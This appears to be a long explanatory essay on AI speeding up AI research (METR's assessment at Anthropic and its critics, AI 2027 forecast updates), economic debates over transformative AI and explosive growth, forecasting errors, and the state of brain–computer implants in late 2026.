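Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing.

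They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

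METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also reported no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year. That would be an important reply to Thorstad, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks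 too.

The finding surprised some experts. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended filing on November 10 it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

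In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that doubling the overall pace would take much more than doubling each researcher's output. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

1. Models get better through better algorithms and through more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double.
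2. Better algorithms need both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, research labor has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required increase is higher still, perhaps ten times.

A tenfold increase would be like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. Cotra noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold gain, but this is weak support. In a review that May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic survey of its staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

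### Other explanations

Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic did not greatly expand the computing power it uses for experiments. Karthik Tadepalli disputes this. He reasons that if AI made researchers several times more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy them more compute to match. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he estimates that allowing for this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding doesn't settle the dispute, because it concerns the compute used to train models, not the compute researchers use to test ideas. If Tadepalli is right, the feedback loop is weaker than it looks, since a company can copy software almost for free but has to buy or rent chips.

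The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thinks the acceleration may have little to do with AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, he points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These learn to work through problems before answering, using a form of trial and error called reinforcement learning. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused the change at OpenAI. Anthropic had no comparable jump until late 2025. Perhaps it had only caught up with a method OpenAI was already using, in which case the industry sped up once rather than twice.

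This fits one of METR's less-quoted results, that the speed-up was only 1.4 times when it included models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more to benchmarks. The catch-up explanation does not account for whatever METR saw in the redacted material, but it predicts a different trend. A new training method would raise the rate of progress once and leave it there, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should keep raising it. A year of data from October 2025 is too little to tell which is happening.

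### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its own measurements on November 18, 2026, in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). Its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of the complex tasks that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model for users).

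An agent's success rate doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. An agent that finishes half its tasks saves less than half of the researcher's time if somebody has to find out which half went wrong. On the other hand, staff can run many agents at once and try things they would never have had time for. The figures show that AI now does real research work at OpenAI, but people still do a lot of it, as the company emphasizes.

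The AI laboratory Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion in October. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The laboratory's internal index of capabilities rose at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

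Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on November 29. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The situation may have changed since October, or he may have meant self-improvement in a looser sense. He gave no measurements, so the October report is still the better evidence about DeepMind.

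Companies also have financial reasons to talk about self-improvement. The Next Web reported that DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, had said in August that it was becoming a key part of the case for investing in AI. He admitted that current revenues could not justify the spending. DeepMind's finding of no significant speed-up is more credible because the company had little to gain from reporting it.

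### AI 2027 and its updates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast that depends on AI speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project, founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company whose AI takes over its programming and then its research, advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it races on. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

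In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures of AI progress were moving at about 65 percent of the pace the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. They revised the figure to about 75 percent in July 2026. But by then Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

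METR's assessment caused a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, roughly the result of crediting AI with 80 percent of the gain METR measured. That put the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given that speed-up less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November.

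All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

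| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

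The methods agree fairly well, but much of their evidence comes from one company over about a year. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI is below about 1.45 rather than 1.7, and the lead over the scenario shrinks. The authors also could not explain why their model had been so wrong. The new dates could therefore be too early or too late, since a model that failed to predict the acceleration may also fail to predict whatever ends it.

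A superhuman AI researcher would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the two as separate questions and breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the METR results greatly strengthen the case for the first stage but only slightly strengthen the case for the second. A twofold speed-up without a compute shortage rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still come later.

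For the third stage, Davidson argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should conclude that research has become more productive, since something must have made progress faster. Tadepalli's explanation avoids this conclusion, because extra chips for experiments could speed up progress without any stage of the loop getting stronger. In a revised version of the essay, Davidson clarified that his estimate of the speed-up depends on accepting METR's report as accurate. He has moved strongly toward expecting fully automated AI research soon, but only moderately toward expecting an intelligence explosion to follow.

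## Cautious accounts of transformative AI

AI could improve very quickly inside a data center while the rest of the world changed slowly, because hospitals would still have to test new treatments and builders would still have to pour concrete. Some economists and computer scientists therefore expect AI to have very large effects that take decades to arrive. AI with effects on that scale is usually called transformative AI, regardless of how intelligent it is.

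### What counts as transformative

Holden Karnofsky helped to found Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work that is now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This leaves a lot to judgment, so he added a longer definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

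- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people later see as the main cause of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and at about the cost of hiring people.
- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, for instance as a very advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weapon.

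Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036. Many readers misunderstood how large a change he meant. Open Philanthropy later explained that people who talk about a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller. It plotted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history and found that the first industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. The confusion has continued anyway. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), some writers use the term for changes on the scale of electricity or the combustion engine, and others for something more drastic.

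AI could be transformative without being superintelligent. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that reads scientific papers, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. Such a system would be transformative if it sped up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it were very bad at running a company or comforting a patient.

AI could also be capable of transforming society for some time before it does so. Suppose a company trains a superintelligence and keeps it in-house for two years of safety tests. Nobody outside the company would live any differently. The system would not yet meet Karnofsky's short definition, because no transition has begun. It would probably meet the longer definition from the first day, since that definition's second condition concerns only what AI could do. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore give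 different dates for transformative AI. Open Philanthropy allowed for a long delay in its forecast, comparing AI to the industrial revolution in 1810, when the eventual effects may already have been close to guaranteed but most had yet to happen.

### Bottlenecks

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. When farmers learned to grow more food with fewer workers, food became cheap, and people spent more of their income on things that were still hard to produce. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* contrasts televisions and food with healthcare and education. Cheap televisions can't replace nurses, so industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending and hold down overall growth, an effect economists call cost disease.

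In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) suggested that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Suppose a hypothetical economy has 100 workers and ten tasks, and every finished product needs one unit of each task. Ten workers do each task, and each worker completes one unit a day, so the economy makes ten products a day. AI then takes over nine of the tasks and does them instantly for free. If the other 90 workers cannot learn the tenth task, the economy still makes ten products a day. If they can all learn it, production rises to 100 a day. Making the AI a million times faster after that would not raise production further.

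Real tasks are not tied together so rigidly, because people can partly make up for less of one with more of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 in the example above and higher when substitution is easier. At an elasticity of 0.2, if AI does its share of the tasks in unlimited amounts, output relative to its starting level is

Y = x / s^(1/4)

where s is the share of tasks that people still do and x is how much labor each of those tasks gets compared with before.

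| Share of tasks AI does | Output if workers stay in their old tasks | Output if all workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 316 times |

The figure of 0.2 comes from the economist Charles Jones, one of the three who wrote about AI and cost disease. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) summarizes his recent work. Jones found that over the past century machines took over roughly 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, which leaves a long tail of tasks that people still do. Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines gradually take over both production and the search for new ideas, and fitted it to historical data. Growth accelerates in their model, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks people still do limit output even after machines have taken over most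 tasks.

Bayesian Investor thinks Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from the low elasticity, and objects that the elasticity stops mattering once AI can do the weak links too. In the simple example, though, the pace of automation matters just as much. If machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, they need about 114 years to reach 90 percent of all tasks, and an 18-fold rise over that period is only about 2.5 percent growth a year. If AI reached 90 percent in ten years, growth would average about 33 percent a year if everyone could move to the remaining tasks, and about 6 percent if nobody could. Bottlenecks therefore guarantee slow growth only if automation is also slow or people have trouble changing jobs.

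Coey (2025) points out that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards even if cost disease kept GDP growth slow. If legal advice became almost free, for example, people who had never been able to afford a lawyer would benefit. But people would spend so little on legal advice that further improvements would hardly affect GDP growth.

### The case for explosive growth

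Tom Davidson set out the opposing case in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He defined explosive growth as the world economy growing by more than 30 percent a year, which would double its size in under three years. At 2 percent, roughly the average American growth rate over the past 150 years, doubling takes 35 years.

The argument starts from a standard formula for output, where A is technology, K is capital (machines and buildings) and L is labor:

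Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Doubling capital while labor stays the same raises output by only 26 percent, because there are no additional workers to run the extra machines. Doubling both doubles output. A richer country can add machines faster than it can add working adults. If AI and robots could do everything workers do, a country could build its labor force as well. More output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce more output. Some of them would do research and improve A, so doubling the inputs would eventually more than double output, and growth would speed up.

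How fast this happens depends heavily on the price of an artificial worker. Suppose each one earns back its cost in a year, its owner spends half of those earnings on building more, and a tenth of them wear out each year. The number of artificial workers then grows by 40 percent a year. If earning back the cost takes five years, the new workers only replace those that wear out.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about whether AI could cause explosive economic growth in a 2023 paper. They considered nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labor broadly, but that nobody could yet be very confident of it.

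The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will leave some essential work that only people can do. Jones's model starts with a fixed set of tasks and a century of data on how slowly machines have taken them over, but no earlier machine had a general ability to learn new tasks. The case for explosive growth assumes that AI will be able to do almost everything, including physical work, and that people will let it. People may keep doing some tasks because customers or the law require it. Growth could still be explosive if people could do without those tasks or needed very few of them.

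In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams describes three claims that people worried about superintelligence often make together: AI will soon do most AI research, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and economic growth will be very fast. Someone can accept the first two and still expect the economy to change slowly.

### AI as normal technology

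The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think its largest effects will take decades. They distinguish four stages between a discovery and its effects on society, and argue that each has its own speed limit.

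- **Invention:** Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models. They can move quickly where AI can practice cheaply, as in games, but some skills can only come from experience in the real world, where mistakes are expensive.
- **Innovation:** Companies turn methods into products. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides with the same title, gives the example of an AI code editor. He argues that testing a model doesn't reveal whether a product built on it will be useful.
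- **Adoption:** A person or an organization decides to use a product. This can be slow where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor studied hospital tools for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and according to Prospect magazine such tools often fail in real use.
- **Diffusion:** Use spreads through the economy, and people change laws, jobs and organizations to suit it. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around electric motors.

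Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn a method into a product. Cars could handle ordinary roads years before companies could sell driverless rides, because so many unusual things happen in traffic. Law is a less dangerous example. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes the path from a language model to a legal research tool and then to the law firms that adopt it. A better language model speeds up only the first part of that path.

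History may be a poor guide to the later stages, however. Electrification needed wires, power stations and new factories, while a chatbot runs on phones and computers that people already own. AI could also help with the slow work of adapting to AI, for instance by writing software that connects it to a company's old records. But AI cannot make a regulator trust it, and a hospital that bought a bad sepsis tool will probably be more careful about buying another.

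Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and replace them with capability and power. A system has capability if it performs tasks well, and power if it can change the world around it. A very capable AI with no access to money, machines or computer networks has little power, and people can refuse to grant that access. They envision more and more human work consisting of directing and checking AI.

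They also made testable predictions. For example, they doubted that AI would do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting elections and similar events, because the outcomes depend so much on chance.

The distinction between capability and power is useful, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because people give power to capable systems and benefit from doing so. A company that checks every decision its AI makes may lose customers to one that doesn't, so people could give up control gradually without anyone choosing to. The idea that AI could greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains would remain coherent even if people wouldn't let such an AI act.

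In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the pseudonymous blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI will spread gradually but denies that this makes it normal. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to conclude from AI's gradual effects that it resembles past technologies. A technology could spread as slowly as electricity and still be much harder to control.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) responded that September to some of their readers. They explained that by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable, and that a middle ground between their view and the *AI 2027* scenario is hard to find.

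By July 2026 Narayanan had begun to state the view more conditionally. The original essay had rejected a "fast takeoff", meaning a sudden jump to superintelligence. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, he said the framework was right "unless and until" something broke with past patterns, and named self-improving AI as one possibility. He took that possibility seriously but thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expected jobs to change radically, and hoped for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI working together. He also called AI a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is close to Karnofsky's definition. His main disagreement with people who expect an explosion is therefore over speed and control.

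### GDP and productivity

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate how much the AI boom had raised American GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. About three-quarters of this went on imports, which don't count toward GDP, so the spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Adding the effect of higher share prices, which make people feel richer and spend more, brought the total to about 0.6 percent. These are gains in the level of GDP since mid-2024, so the effect on annual growth was smaller.

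Furman's estimate covers spending that results from AI but leaves out any gains from AI making work more productive. Those gains are what would make AI transformative. Furman sees signs of them but calls them "debatable and not large".

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also report that AI's effects on total productivity and jobs appear small so far. Businesses are adopting AI quickly, but most still use it very little or not at all. American productivity growth picked up recently, but the paper attributes this mostly to causes that predate generative AI. According to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, growth of about 2.5 percent a year no longer looks like a technology boom once it is adjusted for how intensively businesses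 were using their workers and equipment.

Average productivity can rise only slightly even when a few businesses gain a lot. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), a Chinese news report on whether AI has really raised productivity, says that Furman divides businesses into three groups. Some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI and have seen little benefit so far. Most have not really started. Perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. If all businesses were the same size, and that 10 percent became 20 percent more productive while another 20 percent became 5 percent less productive, the average gain would be only 1 percent. The average would rise as more businesses learned from the successful ones.

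Furman expects this to happen, but at an ordinary pace. His favored forecast is that productivity growth will rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour would then double in 28 years instead of 47, a large difference over a working life but far from explosive growth. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is less hopeful. He told Feng that by his calculation total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labor and capital produces, had fallen in 2026.

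### Forecasts of AI itself

Forecasts of what AI would be able to do have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

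| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
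| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median estimate of around 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

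He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and he had half expected it to return to the earlier pace. He also misread the scores. On the kind of curve that AI progress tends to follow, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so AI can be close to solving a test even when its scores are still very low.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, including some of his own, so they are not a random sample. *AI 2027*, by contrast, expected somewhat faster progress than occurred. But Todd's choice of examples cannot explain errors as large as those in the mathematics and programming forecasts.

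Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This fits *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that invention can advance much faster than adoption. It also fits the explosion forecasts, which place large economic effects after AI has taken over research. The weak growth figures are therefore little help in deciding between the two views.

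Revenue and use at work are more informative, because they measure adoption. Both grew faster than forecasters expected, which counts somewhat against the cautious view, but they started from very little. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $100 billion a year, equal to about 0.3 percent of American GDP.

### Three views compared

The three views make different predictions about the next few years, so some observations would count against one and leave the others standing.

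| | Trend | Explosion | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What changes** | Computing keeps getting cheaper, AI reaches the human level, and people merge with it | AI takes over AI research and then most other intellectual work | People gradually rebuild products, jobs and institutions around AI |
| **How fast** | Human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045 | AI research runs without people within a few years, and years of progress then take months | Decades, even if AI itself improves quickly |
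| **What limits it** | The physics of computing, and the difficulty of connecting brains to machines | Chips for experiments, and ideas that get harder to find | Tasks that AI cannot do, safety testing, and the time people need to change how they work |
| **What would count against it** | Computing per dollar stops improving for several years, or no AI passes Kurzweil and Kapor's test by the end of 2029 | AI does nearly all the research at a leading company for a year or two, and progress does not accelerate | Productivity grows by 10 percent or more a year for several years, or AI replaces most workers in a large, safety-critical industry within a few years |

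## Human–machine hybrids and whether they could keep up with machines

Kurzweil expects people to become part of the superintelligence as hybrids rather than be overtaken by it. In a hybrid, a person and a machine are so closely coupled that they think and act as one. A hybrid could keep up with AI only if the human half adds something the machine lacks, or at least doesn't slow it down.

### Four kinds of merging

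People use "merging" for four things, which are at very different stages:

- **Using AI through a screen:** A person types or talks to a computer and reads or hears the reply. Vinge counted this as intelligence amplification. He thought in 1993 that someone with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.
- **Brain–computer interface:** A device reads signals from the brain, or writes signals to it, and connects it to a computer. Companies and universities are testing these, mostly on people with severe disabilities.
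- **Whole brain emulation:** A computer runs a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain. Nobody is close to doing this for a human.
- **Biological enhancement:** Drugs, or the selection or editing of embryos, improve the brain itself. This is slow, since an embryo takes about twenty years to grow up, and the result still runs on neurons. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, wrote that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context.

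### The argument for merging

Vinge, who expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building AI, saw possible precedents for human–machine hybrids in biology. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnership between organisms drives much of evolution. The crystals are not an encouraging precedent, because in Cairns-Smith's theory organic life eventually stopped depending on them.

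So far, Vinge seems to have been wrong that enhancing humans would be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than building AI. AI now does a good deal of AI research, while the best brain implants let people move a cursor or speak.

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (Forlini, 2026) reports his 2017 warning that people would have to connect their brains to technology or end up useless, "like a pet". Sam Altman made a different argument that year in a blog post called *The Merge*. He expected conflict between any two species that both wanted to dominate the planet, and thought a merger was probably the best outcome because it would put people and AI on one team. He also thought the merger had already begun, because phones directed what people did and social media affected how they felt.

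A recent version is *Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto for brain–computer interfaces. Pugnet contrasts controlling AI from outside with coupling human values and intentions to it directly, and thinks control can hold for only a few years. He also argues that brain data would help to train AI, which could learn what people want from their brains instead of inferring it from what they write.

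All of this assumes that the machine half of a hybrid takes its goals from the human half. Vinge's 2010 notes paraphrase the writer David Brin's idea that the computer could serve as an extra layer of cortex and supply the processing power, while the organic brain supplies desires and goals. But if the machine does nearly all the thinking, someone still has to make it pursue the person's goals, just as with a separate AI, and connecting it to a brain doesn't do that.

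A hybrid that kept its human goals would be only as safe as the human. In 1993 Vinge worried that people had evolved to treat competition as deadly, and he suggested that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than "one based on fang and talon". By 2010 he was a little more hopeful. He still thought extreme amplification would be dangerous if it came abruptly, since people are "naturally bloody-minded", but he noted it could also come gradually.

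### How an interface reads and writes

A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, which a nearby electrode can detect. To let someone with a paralyzed hand control a cursor, a surgeon places electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The person then tries to move the hand in various directions, and software learns which patterns of firing go with which attempted movements. The software can then turn new patterns into cursor movements, while the person watches the screen and corrects any errors.

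Speech decoding works similarly. The participant tries to speak, the software estimates which sounds the mouth would have made, and a language model helps choose the most likely words. In both cases the system decodes an attempted action rather than a finished thought.

The signals also change over time, because electrodes shift slightly and the brain changes. Users may then have to stop and retrain the software. Neuralink is trying to reduce this retraining by learning from old recordings. Łysoń (2026) says in the Polish news report *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that the company had collected more than 50,000 hours of brain activity from its participants. Nobody had labeled most of it in detail, and it had long gone unused.

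Writing to the brain means passing a current through an electrode so that nearby neurons fire. This already has medical uses. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites stimulators that respond to epileptic activity or adjust to the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and an experiment in which artificial touch signals helped a user control a robotic arm.

These systems send simple signals to places where scientists roughly understand the effect. Nobody knows which neurons to stimulate, in which order, to teach someone contract law. In 1993, Vinge thought a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but only if engineers understood the fine structure of vision and could place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. He thought adding a new high-speed path to an adult brain would be much harder, and suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose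 brains could grow around the connection.

Jiang argues that physical skills would be especially hard to upload. If an implant copied a pianist's brain activity into a beginner, the pattern would not fit, because the beginner has different hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. An interface might help the beginner learn faster by giving better feedback, but the beginner would still have to practice. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas could be written directly into the brain.

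### Implants in late 2026

Forlini reports that by November 2026 about 26 people were using Neuralink's implant, up from seven a year earlier, and that its rival Synchron had implanted 15 of its own. No such implant was on the American market, but Chad Bouton, who runs another company in the field, thought the regulator might clear one in the next three or four years.

In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who was paralyzed from the neck down, became the first patient to receive a Neuralink implant. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Arbaugh can now play chess and video games by thinking about moving the cursor, where he used to tap a screen with a stick in his mouth. The implant reads from his motor cortex but doesn't write to it, so he sees an AI's answers on a screen like everybody else. Vance's description of him as having AI fused into his brain is therefore misleading.

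Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so someone who picked the right square out of 1,024 once a second would score about 10 bits per second. According to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, three volunteers at Stanford reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second in 2017. Antipov's Russian news report *Рекорд мозга* (2026) gives Neuralink's latest figure as 11.32.

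Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second is excellent for someone who cannot move a hand. But able-bodied people manage 8 to 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), so the record is only about 13 to 42 percent faster. An increase from 3.7 to 11.32 in nine years means doubling about every five and a half years. If that continued, the record would reach about 120 bits per second by 2045, though two results from different tests are a weak basis for a trend.

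Musk expects much faster growth. In a 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he predicted rates of 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. About half that time has passed, and Neuralink would have to improve its record almost 90,000-fold to reach a million.

The best evidence that brain implants are useful in everyday life comes from speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes the body, used his implant without researchers present for about 3,800 hours over two years, or roughly five hours a day, and worked full time. In another study, a person with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute by attempting finger movements, with 1.6 percent of the words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant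 allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

Two newer ventures aim more directly at merging people with AI. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, raised a $252 million seed round in January 2026. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI, which Altman runs, announced that it was among the investors and promised an interface with "much higher bandwidth". Subsense, which Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September, wants people to inhale tiny particles that would travel to the brain. A cap with magnetic coils would control them. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Subsense had raised $27 million, was experimenting on mice, and showed visitors a non-working model of the cap.

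| Organization | Connection to the brain | Shown in patients | Announced or hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads inside the cortex | Control of computers and robotic arms, in about 26 people | Restored sight, and eventually "symbiosis" with AI |
| Synchron | 16 electrodes in a blood vessel, without opening the skull | Control of computers and phones, in 15 people | Possibly the first implant on the American market |
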